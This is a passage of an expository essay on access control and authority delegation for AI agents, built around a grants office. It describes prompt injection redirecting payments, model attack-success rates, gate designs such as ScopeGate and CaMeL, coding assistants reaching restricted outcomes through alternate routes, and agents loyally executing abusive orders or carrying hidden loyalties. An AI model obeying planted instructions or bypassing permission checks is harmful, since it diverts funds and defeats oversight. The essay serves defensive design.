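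Their main innovation is requiring proof from a third party. Hall's token could require the personnel system to have confirmed, within the last minute, that the person logged in is the director. Each request would then need a new confirmation. Once the personnel system listed Meyer as director, Hall's token and every copy of it would stop working. A copy she gave to Tan would never have worked for him, because he was never the director.

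This condition ties the token to the office by checking a list of who holds the office, so, as at the German bank, access ends only when somebody updates the personnel record. The design also has a technical drawback, because only the service that issued a token can check it. Birgisson and colleagues say that the design's only real advantages over older, more flexible systems are speed and ease of adoption.

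### Whom to blame

An object in KeyKOS can't tell who sent it a request. Its owner can attach an 8-bit number to each capability she hands out, which distinguishes up to 256 groups of clients, but a copy has the same number as the original. Miller, Donnelley and Karp, in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, called the lack of any record of whom to blame the one old criticism of capabilities that nobody had refuted. They answered it with a protocol called Horton. Suppose Hall wants to let Ruiz use the archive:

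1. Hall's own requests reach the archive through an object labelled "Hall".
2. Instead of giving Ruiz that object, Hall's software asks the archive to make one for Ruiz.
3. The archive makes an object labelled "Ruiz" and seals it so that only Ruiz's software can open it.
4. Hall's software passes on the sealed package. Ruiz's software opens it with the archive's help, which proves that the package came from the archive.

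The seal prevents Hall from using Ruiz's object and having the archive blame Ruiz. Because the archive takes part in the last step, Hall can't give Ruiz access to a fake archive. If Ruiz misbehaves, the archive can shut off her object without affecting Hall.

Hall does not have to introduce Ruiz this way. She can give Ruiz her own access instead, and the archive then attributes everything Ruiz does to Hall. The log therefore identifies the person responsible for a request, who is not always the person who made it.

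The Horton label can stand for a person or a post. If Hall and then Meyer use the label "Director", their requests look the same in the log. If the label is "Hall", the log identifies her but doesn't show whether she was acting as director. The office could record both the person and the post by logging the label together with the switch that the request passed through.

### Who can reach application 417?

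Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that capabilities make it harder than access lists do to find out who can reach an object. Forwarders add to the difficulty because some routes to an object then run through other programs. In 1984 Karger and Andrew Herbert argued that a security officer investigating an incident needs to know who has access to the object involved, and proposed giving the officer a list of everyone with permission. Miller and Shapiro point out that such a list would omit anyone who had access through a forwarder. If Ruiz had shared her draft with Tan through a forwarder, as is good practice, Tan's name would not be on the list. The KeyKOS designers planned a database that would record every connection and when it changed, but in 1986 they had only a prototype.

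Habitat Chronicles concedes that nobody can know for certain who has access in a capability system, but argues that access lists have the same problem because people share passwords. The Norwegian hospital staff who borrowed each other's accounts are an example. But sharing a password usually breaks a rule, and an employer can punish it, while capability systems are meant to let people pass capabilities on.

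The registry can at least list the people to whom it issued forwarders. For everyone else, an auditor can trace the connections and get an answer of "no" or "maybe". For the supplier of the fraud program, the answer is "no" if the check found no connection, and it stays "no" as long as the office adds none. The hospital's attribute rules couldn't guarantee that. For staff whose programs can all send each other capabilities, the answer is "maybe".

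## AI agents with tools: checking each action outside the model

The grants office's agent reads what applicants write, and it can create payment orders. Suppose application 417 contains a passage, meant for the agent and not for Ruiz, that asks it to send the money to a different bank account. If the agent follows this instruction, it will create a payment order for that account, although no applicant has permission to create one. This is prompt injection, and it makes the agent a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler was, because the agent uses its own permission to act on an account number the applicant supplied.

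An agent is harder to repair than the compiler was. People wrote the compiler's code, so they knew which authority each line was supposed to use. An agent works out its next step while it runs, from one body of text that mixes Ruiz's request, the office's rules and the applicant's letter. Zheng, Zhang and Mao argue in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) that this mixing lets any source fill in any part of an action. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result to a named project. The PDFs should affect only the report's contents, but hidden text in one of them could change which project receives it. The agent could also choose the wrong project by accident, if it mistakes a table heading for the project's name.

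Developers train models to distrust instructions in the material they read, and some systems use another model to look for such instructions. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) accepts that these defences can reduce attacks, but points out that they still rely on a probabilistic judgement about whether text is an instruction. Asking the agent whether its own action is allowed helps even less, since a passage that misled it into proposing the action can also mislead it about the rules. The alternative is to treat everything the model produces as a request, and to have ordinary software approve or refuse it under rules the model can't change.

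### Offering a tool and authorising a call

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library that passes the model's requests on to the tools. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three frameworks to find out what happens between the model's request and the action (*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, 2026). The three were LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit.

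He distinguishes offering a tool from authorising a call. The grants office offers its agent a tool by putting "create payment order" on the agent's menu. It authorises a call by deciding that the agent may create this order, for €4,200, payable to this account. The "capability gates" of his title are such menus, not tokens. All three frameworks let developers choose the menu, but by default none of them checked the values in each call against a policy and refused calls that didn't match. A framework may check that an account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. Stripe's toolkit also limits the types of action and what its key can access, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model chose.

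Mellafe Zuvic doesn't call this a software flaw. The frameworks leave the decision to the developer, who can add a check or a human approval step. He also did not examine Stripe's remote service, which may have checks of its own. To show that the gap matters, he gave LangChain a fixed request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried it out on a simulated payment system.

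The gap matters because planted text can lead models to make such requests. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted text that presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task, and counted how often each model attempted the action. The mean rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagships. Rates varied widely within each group. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a flagship, never attempted the action, while the cheaper GPT-4o mini always did. Rates also depended on the wording of the planted text. Gemma 3 12B ignored a crude version of the attack every time but followed the task-like version in 57% of trials.

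These rates count attempts in a sandbox, not losses, but even the lower one is too high for an office to rely on. If 10 of the 1,000 applications a year contained such text, and the agent responded to each independently at the average flagship's rate, the chance of at least one attempt would be

1 − (1 − 0.189)^10 ≈ 88%.

A better model would lower this figure, though the office would be trusting a test that used one person's examples.

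### A gate in front of the tools

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, combines a decision point and an enforcement point between the model and its tools. It allows a call only if all of these hold:

1. The policy covers the tool.
2. Every restricted argument, such as the payee's account, is on the list of allowed values.
3. The amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the action must not happen twice, the request comes with a unique key that identifies repeats.

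The gate refuses the request if any error occurs, and no language model takes part in the decision. The decision doesn't depend on why the model made the request, so the gate works the same way whether someone tampered with the model in training or planted text misled it.

The lists have to come from somewhere the model can't influence, or the text that changed the request could also change the list. This is awkward for the grants office because account numbers arrive in the applications that the agent reads. A clerk, not the agent, would have to enter each one in a payee register. The gate should also compare the account with the one registered for that application. If it accepted any registered account, one applicant could divert another's grant to himself.

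ScopeGate blocked the payout request that LangChain had carried out. It also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, although those tests had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted an amount that wasn't a number. In another test, a model acting as the attacker received the reason for each refusal and had 40 rounds to find a way through. It made 29 unauthorised requests, and ScopeGate blocked them all.

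The evidence is still thin. One person wrote the gate and designed its tests, the payments were simulated, and the attacker was a single model with a small budget. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls, but even if those calls had been a random sample of real work, the true rate of wrong refusals could be as high as about a quarter.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, intervenes earlier by keeping outside text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose Ruiz asks the agent to prepare the payment for application 417 and write to the applicant:

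1. A planning model sees Ruiz's request but not the application. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, which reads the application, finds the applicant's details, creates the payment order and sends a letter.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from the application, the interpreter gives the text to another model, which has no tools. This model returns a value, such as an email address.
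4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

Planted text can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never reads it. It can still change a value, for example by getting the reading model to return the wrong account number. The labels are meant to catch this. The office's policy could require the account in a payment order to come from the payee register and refuse an account labelled as coming from an application. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but they are more like the marks on data that Rajani and colleagues proposed than tokens that authorise their holder.

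A narrow answer can still have large consequences. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a workflow that asks a source whether a confidential draft is approved for release, with only "yes" or "no" allowed as an answer. If the grants office's plan asked the reading model whether the director had approved an exception, a sentence in the application could lead the model to answer "yes". The policy has to check where the answer came from as well as its format.

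CaMeL resists attacks well but may fail to complete many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), against 59 for SecureClaw. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), an undefended agent using GPT-4o completed about 81% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks. The 30% is probably a low estimate of what CaMeL can do, since a competitor ran it through an adapter, and the underlying models may have differed. But CaMeL fixes its plan before reading the material, so some loss is to be expected.

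The approach also uses more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and reports that the models processed 1.88 times as much text as an undefended agent did. Manipulated images could still mislead the reading model, even when the system compared two models' readings of the page.

CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole task, such as "no payment order until somebody has issued the decision". Nikolaou and colleagues' extension converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and checks every path through it before any tool runs. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and tries again. Because the diagram simplifies loops, the check can reject some safe plans.

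### What a token binds

Other 2026 designs let the agent plan as it goes and give it narrow tokens, much as KeyKOS gave its programs capabilities. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap issues a token for each approved request. The agent names the action and picks a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine then checks, among other things, that the policy allows this purpose and that the agent has obtained the permissions this step depends on and won't end up with a forbidden combination. Protected arguments, such as a payee, must not rest on untrusted text alone. A gateway checks the signed token before the call reaches the tool. The declared purpose is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model supplies it.

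DelegateGuard, by Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), is for agents that hand parts of a task to other agents. Trusted software turns the user's request into a grant, and each agent can pass on only a narrower grant.

| | AgentCap | DelegateGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | one agent in one session | one agent |
| What it permits | one action on one resource, for a declared purpose | a set of operations on data with certain labels, for a purpose |
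| Control over destinations | protected arguments need support from trusted text | a list of allowed destinations |
| When it ends | after a set time or number of calls, or when the agent's trust score drops too low | when someone revokes it, or any grant it came from |
| What the holder can pass on | the same action and resource, with no more time or calls | nothing outside the original's purpose, labels, operations and destinations |
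| Median time per check | 67 microseconds to issue, 80 to verify | 1–2 microseconds |

AgentCap's digital signatures probably account for most of the difference in time, and both figures are negligible compared with a language model's response time. On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut successful attacks on GPT-4o from 45.6% to 5.1%, and on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4, which is a more important drawback than the added time. Some of the remaining attacks targeted only the agent's written output, which no check on tools can stop. The others used arguments or sources that the policy did not protect.

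In DelegateGuard's main test with a live model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked tasks to 9, and the agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks. All nine leaks went through review comments that the agent was allowed to post on a code project and that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check of this type can prevent such leaks. The check considers only the holder, purpose, labels, operation and destination, so two messages that match on all five get the same answer, whatever they contain. If the grants office let its agent publish reasons for decisions, planted text could get it to include another applicant's details. A filter that reads the content can catch this. The one Tran-Truong and colleagues tried stopped every leak but let through only 20% of ordinary tasks.

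DelegateGuard's handling of cancelled work suits an office whose holder changes. When a user cancels a task, an agent further down the chain may still be working on it. A fixed list of allowed destinations would let that agent send its result, because the destination is still on the list. DelegateGuard blocked the result in all five tests of this case. If Hall's tasks ran under a grant to the director, revoking the grant when she left would stop every agent still working for her.

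Neither token limits how much several agents may do in total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. AgentCap's rule, as written, keeps each recipient's number of calls within the original limit but doesn't limit the total. To prevent this, the office needs a shared record in which each agent reserves part of the limit before acting.

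Bouras and colleagues measured what separate permissions add. They had four agents cooperate on repairing small programs, with one running tests and another editing code, and planted text in the files or in the test output. They made 75 runs under each of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
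| List of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| Separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped because the planted actions looked like ordinary project work. The shared policy had to allow editing because one agent needed it, so the agent that read the planted text could edit too. The work took longer with separate permissions, partly, it seems, because agents kept retrying refused actions. The experiment covered only one model and five small repairs, but the grants office could use the same division. One agent would read applications and have no access to payments, and another would create payment orders from issued decisions and never read an application.

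### Models as gatekeepers

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can interpret an email in which Hall delegates an approval to Novak until Friday. This raises the question of whether a separate model could apply the office's rules.

Models did poorly in early tests of applying access rules. The OrgAccess benchmark (2025) gave them a user's permissions and a request, and asked whether to grant full access, partial access or none. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) summarises it as showing that even strong models like GPT-4.1 struggle with several interacting rules. With one permission to consider, GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1 on cases that called for full access and 0.74 on cases that called for refusal. With five permissions, both scores fell to 0.27. Random guessing among three equally common answers would score about 0.33, so some of the difficulty may lie in the benchmark itself. A language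 model wrote its questions, and people only partly checked them.

Newer models do much better on a cleaner test. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios in which the requested action stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund is allowed under an active delegation and forbidden after the delegation is withdrawn. A model that always approves or always refuses is wrong half the time. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's Safeguard were right on all 160 test cases.

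Jing and colleagues also used 1,215 requests from public examples for two policy engines, programs that evaluate formal access rules:

| Reviewer | Correct | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Lawful requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 84.2% | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | 656 |

Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request, letting a user open a folder because he owned a document inside it. All the models in the study have public weights, and the strongest models of late 2026 presumably do at least as well. Some of the public examples may have been in the models' training data.

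Adding a second reviewer didn't help much. Requiring both Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard to approve an action removed the one wrong approval, but also 171 correct ones. A reviewer can also look safe because it fails to answer. With one answer format, Qwen3.5-9B gave no usable decision on 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, and each failure blocked the action. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) warns that models that write database queries may make both errors, by breaking the role rules or by rejecting questions that the permitted data could answer.

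The policy engine is better than a model at checking requests against rules that an office can state formally. It supplied the correct answers in this test, and an applicant's prose can't mislead it. A model is useful for evidence in ordinary language, such as Hall's email. But the application can mislead a model that reads it, so the office should show the model only the request, the rules and the evidence of permission.

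### Blocked work and the people who write the rules

Strict checks get in the way of legitimate work. Jing and colleagues warn that users frustrated by wrong refusals may switch the check off or grant broader permissions, as Sørlandet hospital did. An agent can avoid some of these refusals by finding another way to do the task. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for the same report, one that processes approved records locally and one that sends a larger set to an outside service. If both meet the user's needs, the agent should choose the one that fits its existing permissions before asking for more.

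The harder objection is that somebody has to write the policies, and small mistakes have large effects. Tran-Truong and colleagues varied only the initial grant in DelegateGuard. With a careful grant, none of the 45 attacks succeeded. Adding one extra outside destination for convenience let 30 succeed. When the grant mistakenly omitted permission to send anything, all 45 ordinary tasks were blocked. Software can find some of these mistakes in advance. AgentCap's checker found that one policy made the permission to delete a customer impossible to obtain, because two rules contradicted each other. But the checker can't determine whether the office meant to grant a permission.

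Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their AgentDojo policies by hand, using the benchmark's task descriptions. An office doesn't know its future tasks, so its policies would probably fit less well. They also tested Progent, a system in which a model writes the policy for each task. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78% for AgentCap. It often fell short because the generated policy left out a legitimate value.

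Models can also draft standing rules. In the tests of *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), models translated help-desk requests into access policies with success rates from 24.2% to 96.9%. Several were nearly perfect on simple requests, but only the most capable handled abstract ones reliably. Even the best model got about 3 policies in 100 wrong. A wrong policy does more harm than a wrong decision because it applies to every later request until somebody notices. A person could approve each draft, though the managers in the access reviews tended to keep whatever was on the list.

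Bouras and colleagues found a workable compromise for short tasks. A model proposes the permissions after seeing only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and ordinary software then locks those permissions before any agent reads the files. In 2 of 75 runs, the proposal left out a permission that the repair needed.

A system can record a policy correctly and still issue a credential that permits more than the policy does. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy says so, but the system issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver anything to anyone. At the grants office, an order to pay application 417's grant into its registered account could likewise become a general permission to create payment orders.

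## Proposals for AI agents that hold an organisational role

The gates in the last section compare an agent's actions with rules that its own office wrote. A bank that receives a payment order from the grants office's agent can't see those rules. It has to find out whether the agent works for the office, who gave it the job, and whether that person still has the power to do so.

Few organisations could show this today. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right. Another 45.6% run them on shared keys, which don't identify the agent that acted. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no digital identity framework now in force covers AI agents. However, Vietnam has drafted a law that would link software to its owner's identity, and NIST has started work on the subject.

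### A token that names the agent and its user

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. Suppose Hall wants an agent to deal with the bank for her:

1. She logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token stating who she is.
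2. She registers the agent and gets a second token that identifies it and can list its limitations.
3. She signs a third token, the delegation. It refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission ends.
4. The bank checks the tokens with the provider before it accepts an instruction.

The bank then knows that it is dealing with Hall's AI agent and what she has allowed it to do. Hall could also give the agent separate credentials for her office work and her private life, so that a service would refuse to let it use office files to fill in a personal form.

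But the delegation comes from Hall, so the agent's authority rests on her signature and not on the director's post. This is true even if she logged in through the office's own system, in which case the first token may show that she works there. Each service should also run its own sign-in. South and colleagues warn that if an agent skips this to save time and just presents its token, the service has less assurance that the token is still current.

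An outdated token can have legal consequences too. Under US agency law, an organisation can be responsible for the actions of someone who reasonably appeared to act for it, even if it never gave permission. South and colleagues expect verifiable delegations to reduce disputes about whether someone appeared to have authority. But a delegation that outlasts Hall's job could increase them, because it gives the bank a good reason to trust her agent.

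### A certificate of office

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a system of codes that, by GLEIF's count, identifies more than 3.4 million legal entities. It also sets the rules for a digital credential that certifies a person's official role in one of them. Under GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), the grants office would get one for Hall in four steps:

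1. The office's authorised representatives meet Hall, usually on a live video call without filters or avatars. They send her a message to sign, which proves that she controls the digital wallet that will hold the credential.
2. They sign an authorisation that names her and her role, and send it to an accredited issuer.
3. The issuer repeats the identity check and looks for her role in an official public source, such as a business register. If there is none, it asks for documents such as notarised statutes, board minutes or a certificate of incumbency. The office's own website doesn't count.
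4. Two of the issuer's staff sign the credential, which contains the office's code, Hall's legal name and her role.

This helps with the problem that anyone who can edit a role system's list of members can give someone the role. An administrator who added Hall's cousin as director would also have to produce board minutes. The requirement makes a quiet appointment harder, but the issuer can't settle a dispute about whether the board had the right to appoint him.

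When Hall leaves, the office's representatives must cancel the authorisation, and the issuer then cancels the credential within an agreed time. If the representatives forget, no other step in this process cancels the authorisation.

The strict check covers Hall but not her agent. If no document proves a role, the office can ask for a second kind of credential, for roles specific to one engagement. *Interoperable Digital Identity and Patient Matching*, a guide from the health data standards body HL7, treats this credential as the way to delegate a specific authority to an AI agent. A bank can therefore have strong evidence that Hall is the director and weaker evidence about what her agent may do.

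### A record that every use consults

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) start from the organisation in *Provable Authority*. They are executives of ChainIT, the company that develops the protocol. Their paper describes a design and reports no trials.

The organisation keeps a record of who may act, in which role, for what purpose, within what limits and between which dates. Each amendment creates a new version and keeps the old one, so an auditor can look up who had which powers on any past day. A person with authority under this record can grant an agent narrower authority. A second record describes the grant, including permitted payees, amounts and the conditions for ending it.

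The second record is "not a bearer credential", so the agent can't use it as a pass. It proves that somebody granted the authority, and the system consults the current version of the organisation's record to decide whether the grant still counts. A payment then goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a payment. Software computes a digest, a short code that changes if the payee, account, amount or any other material detail changes.
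2. A rules engine checks the agent's identity, its grant, the organisation's record and evidence such as sanctions lists.
3. The system reserves the amount against the agent's spending limit.
4. It issues a credential that works once, for this digest only, and expires within seconds or minutes.
5. Software in front of the payment network recomputes the digest from the actual instruction, uses up the credential and sends the payment.

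Ten conditions must hold at the moment of payment. The agent can do only what the person, the organisation, the grant and the budget all allow, whereas the Tymshare compiler could do anything that either of its two authorities allowed.

Looking up the live record for every small payment would be slow, so the system can use a recent signed copy of its status. If the copy dates from time s, a check at time t accepts it only if

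t − s ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the organisation's policy).

A routine payment to a known payee can rely on an older copy of the authorisation, but an irreversible payment or a payment to a new payee requires a live check. Evidence such as the sanctions list has a separate age limit, because the authorisation can be current when the list is out of date.

In Blackburn and colleagues' example, a finance director named Jane can approve payments up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. She authorizes a purchasing agent to pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month.

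| What the agent proposes | What happens |
|---|---|
| $3,800 to an approved supplier | The payment goes through without a person |
| Two payments of $4,000 at once, with $5,000 left for the month | One goes through, and the system refuses the other |
| $50,000 to a new supplier | Jane and a second person must approve that exact payment |

The second row prevents several agents that each stay within a limit from exceeding it together. In the third, the approval covers one payment and doesn't enlarge the agent's grant. If a fraudster changed the supplier's bank account after Jane approved, the digest would change and her approval would no longer apply.

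### The director leaves at noon

Suppose Hall has delegated the preparation of payment orders to an agent, which prepares about four a day. The office dismisses her at noon on Thursday 3 September. The agent may have a 30-day token that started at 9.00 on 1 September, an 8-hour token that started at 9.00 on 3 September and that its software renews automatically, or no lasting token and a check at each use. The table shows when the agent has to stop in each case.

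| | Office updates its record at noon | Office updates its record at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day token | 9.00 on 1 October | 9.00 on 1 October |
| 8-hour token | 17.00 on 3 September | 1.00 on 4 September |
| Check at each use | noon on 3 September | midnight |

With the 30-day token, the agent could keep working for almost 28 days and prepare about 78 orders for someone who no longer works there. The 8-hour token cuts this to two or three orders if the office updates its record at once. If the update waits for a nightly feed like the German bank's, the agent gets a fresh 8-hour token at 17.00, because the record still lists Hall as director.

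The delays add up, as they did for Capital One's stolen credentials. If the office takes d hours to update its record and a token lasts L hours, the agent can keep acting for up to d + L hours after its role ends. If the system instead checks the record at each use, L is the maximum age of the copy it accepts. If nobody updates the record for three weeks, even that check gives the wrong answer for three weeks.

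A long-lived token is less dangerous if the office can revoke it. South and colleagues let a delegation include an address where services can check whether it has been revoked, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a delegation that expires on a set date unless it is revoked earlier. Either works well if services check for revocation before each action and someone at the office remembers to revoke the delegation.

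It is less obvious what should stop at noon. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat delegation as a contract with conditions that the system checks at each request. They store delegations as links in a graph, much as relationship-based systems store the link between a doctor and a patient. The grants office could draw the links in two ways:

- The agent acts for Hall, and Hall is director. When the office deletes the second link, the agent loses the director's powers. It can still help Hall with anything she may do as a private person, such as requesting her old payslips.
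- The agent acts for the director, and Hall is director. When the office deletes the second link, the agent keeps its powers and stops taking Hall's instructions. Meyer, her successor, can direct it as soon as the office adds a link for her.

Authority granted by a person suits a personal assistant. An agent that serves an office is better suited to authority granted by the organisation, because nightly checks and half-finished payments must continue after a director leaves. In South and colleagues' delegation, the authority comes from a person. ChainIT's protocol lets either a person or an organisation grant it, but in the example Jane does, so a company that copied the example would have to decide in advance whether the agent's authority ends when the person who granted it leaves the job.

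None of these checks can reverse a payment that went out at 11.59, and the agent may also remember Hall's instructions. If she told it on Monday to process her cousin's applications first, an agent that acts for the director may still be doing so under Meyer, with valid permissions throughout. The office could list standing instructions with the name of whoever gave them, and ask each new director to confirm or delete them.

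### What the agent can do by another route

Credentials control an agent only if they are checked on every route to an action. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested this in three assistants that write and run code: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They listed 599 outcomes that require authority, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords. For each of 13 configurations, they worked out the smallest group of participants that could bring about each outcome. A participant could be the assistant, the user or a second model that reviews requests.

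| Configuration | Outcomes the system can bring about | Outcomes the assistant can bring about alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, build mode | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, plan mode | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, default mode | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, "yolo" mode | 552 | 545 |

Despite its name, "Full access" in Codex adds only two outcomes. It mainly lets the assistant do alone what previously needed a second participant. In OpenCode, the assistant has exactly the same authority in plan mode as in build mode. Plan mode looks like a restricted role because it blocks the normal tool for editing files, but the assistant can still run commands that edit them. Gemini CLI's plan mode removes the ability to run commands and leaves only 76 outcomes.

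The grants office could make OpenCode's mistake by giving its agent the Drafter role and blocking the "issue decision" button, but still letting the agent write directly to the decisions database. Comparing the role's name with its permission list wouldn't reveal the gap. Someone has to look for every way the agent could issue a decision.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish adding a participant whose consent is necessary from adding one that can act alone. Each helper agent that Codex starts has the same authority as its parent. If Hall's agent has started helpers, the office must stop them all at noon. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such chains of delegation.

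The counts cover what a system could do, not how often it does it, and they don't distinguish between a model and a human as reviewer. They stay the same when a model replaces the user as reviewer in Codex's automatic mode, although the same planted text might mislead both the reviewing model and the model it reviews.

### An order that passes every check

Now suppose Hall is still director. The director may order a review of any past grant, and a review can end in a demand for repayment. Hall's brother is running for mayor in one district. She gives the agent a list of twelve local groups that support his opponent and tells it to review their grants.

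Blackburn and colleagues give a general rule with six conditions for any use of authority. With details invented for the grants office, Hall's order meets them all:

| Condition | Hall's order |
|---|---|
| The system has identified the person well enough | Hall logged in with her fingerprint |
| The organisation's record gives her the authority | The director may order reviews |
| Current evidence and policy permit its use | No alert or legal hold applies |
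| The action is within scope | The office made all twelve grants |
| The necessary people have approved | Orders for fewer than 20 reviews need no second person |
| The action fits the budget | The office can afford twelve more reviews this month |

The record also restricts the purpose, but Hall can choose "routine compliance review" from the menu. The agent acts for the right office on the instructions of the right officeholder, and better credentials would only give stronger proof of that. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not stop malicious conduct by people who satisfy the formal rules. GLEIF states that a valid credential does not show that an organisation is honest or complies with the law.

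Human caseworkers might have noticed whose supporters were on the list. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the much larger example of South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, when some military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. Forethought concludes that aligning an AI system with its principal is not enough, because a system that loyally served someone staging a coup would be catastrophic.

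### Law, logs and outside examiners

One answer is law-following AI, training the agent to obey the law and not just its instructions. If Hall explained why she had chosen the twelve groups, the agent could refuse, because using a public office to help a relative's campaign is presumably illegal. If she sent only the list, the order would look routine, and if the agent asked for a reason, she could invent one.

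Even with full information, somebody has to decide what the law requires. Forethought supports the idea but leaves open which laws an agent should follow, in which settings, and how it should judge whether an act is likely to be illegal. If an agent accepted the executive's own legal opinions as settled law, the executive could easily satisfy it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the US executive branch, needs reform so that biased opinions don't approve harmful uses of AI. They also ask how designers could build legal limits into military AI without letting an enemy exploit them.

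A second approach exposes the agent's work to other people rather than changing its judgement. Forethought proposes that the US government log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records, and that software automatically report suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. O'Keefe and colleagues raise, as research questions, the similar ideas of AI systems alerting Congress by themselves or complying automatically with subpoenas and court orders.

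A log could expose Hall, because the twelve reviews she ordered look more suspicious together than separately. If the office made 1,000 grants and 100 went to that district, the chance that twelve picked at random would all be there is less than one in a trillion. She could reply that she had received a tip about fraud in the district. The log can't show that she is lying, but it gives an investigator a reason to ask for the tip. This works only if the investigator doesn't report to Hall.

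Requiring a second person's approval depends on the same condition. Forethought suggests such rules for autonomous weapons, along with a cap on how much autonomous force one person can command. In the grants office, Novak might approve the reviews because each is valid on its own, or because Hall decides on his promotion. An auditor who sees the whole list and whom Hall can't dismiss would be a better choice. The delay would do little harm in a grant review but could matter in a war, and Forethought accepts that some of its rules could slow the adoption of AI.

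A third approach is to test the agent before the office uses it. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes that Congress give the Government Accountability Office, or a new body outside the president's control, legal authority to test the models that government uses. The body would check whether the models put the law above any official, and would report to Congress.

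Such an examiner would need more than the ability to question a model. The think tank cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only the auditors with access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded. The think tank argues that AI companies might agree to such testing because it gives them a good reason to refuse if an official asks for a hidden loyalty.

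Even an agent without a hidden loyalty could carry out Hall's list, because the list looks like ordinary work. An examiner could test the agent in advance with similar orders, but Forethought thinks current methods for measuring lawfulness are insufficient.

### What a successor can learn

These safeguards all produce clearer rules and better records. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues that this can help a later government that wants to abuse them. Courts and auditors want a public agency's AI to give consistent answers with written reasons, so the agency builds a review layer that passes or flags each proposed action. A new leader inherits that layer, and his staff can reword and resubmit a measure until it passes. Human officials might refuse to help or leak what the staff are doing, but the review layer keeps giving consistent feedback without alerting anyone.

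Peterson's model shows how quickly attempts add up. Let N be the number of kinds of decision that go through review, M the number of versions that staff can try for each, and q the chance that one version passes and does lasting damage. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^(M × N).

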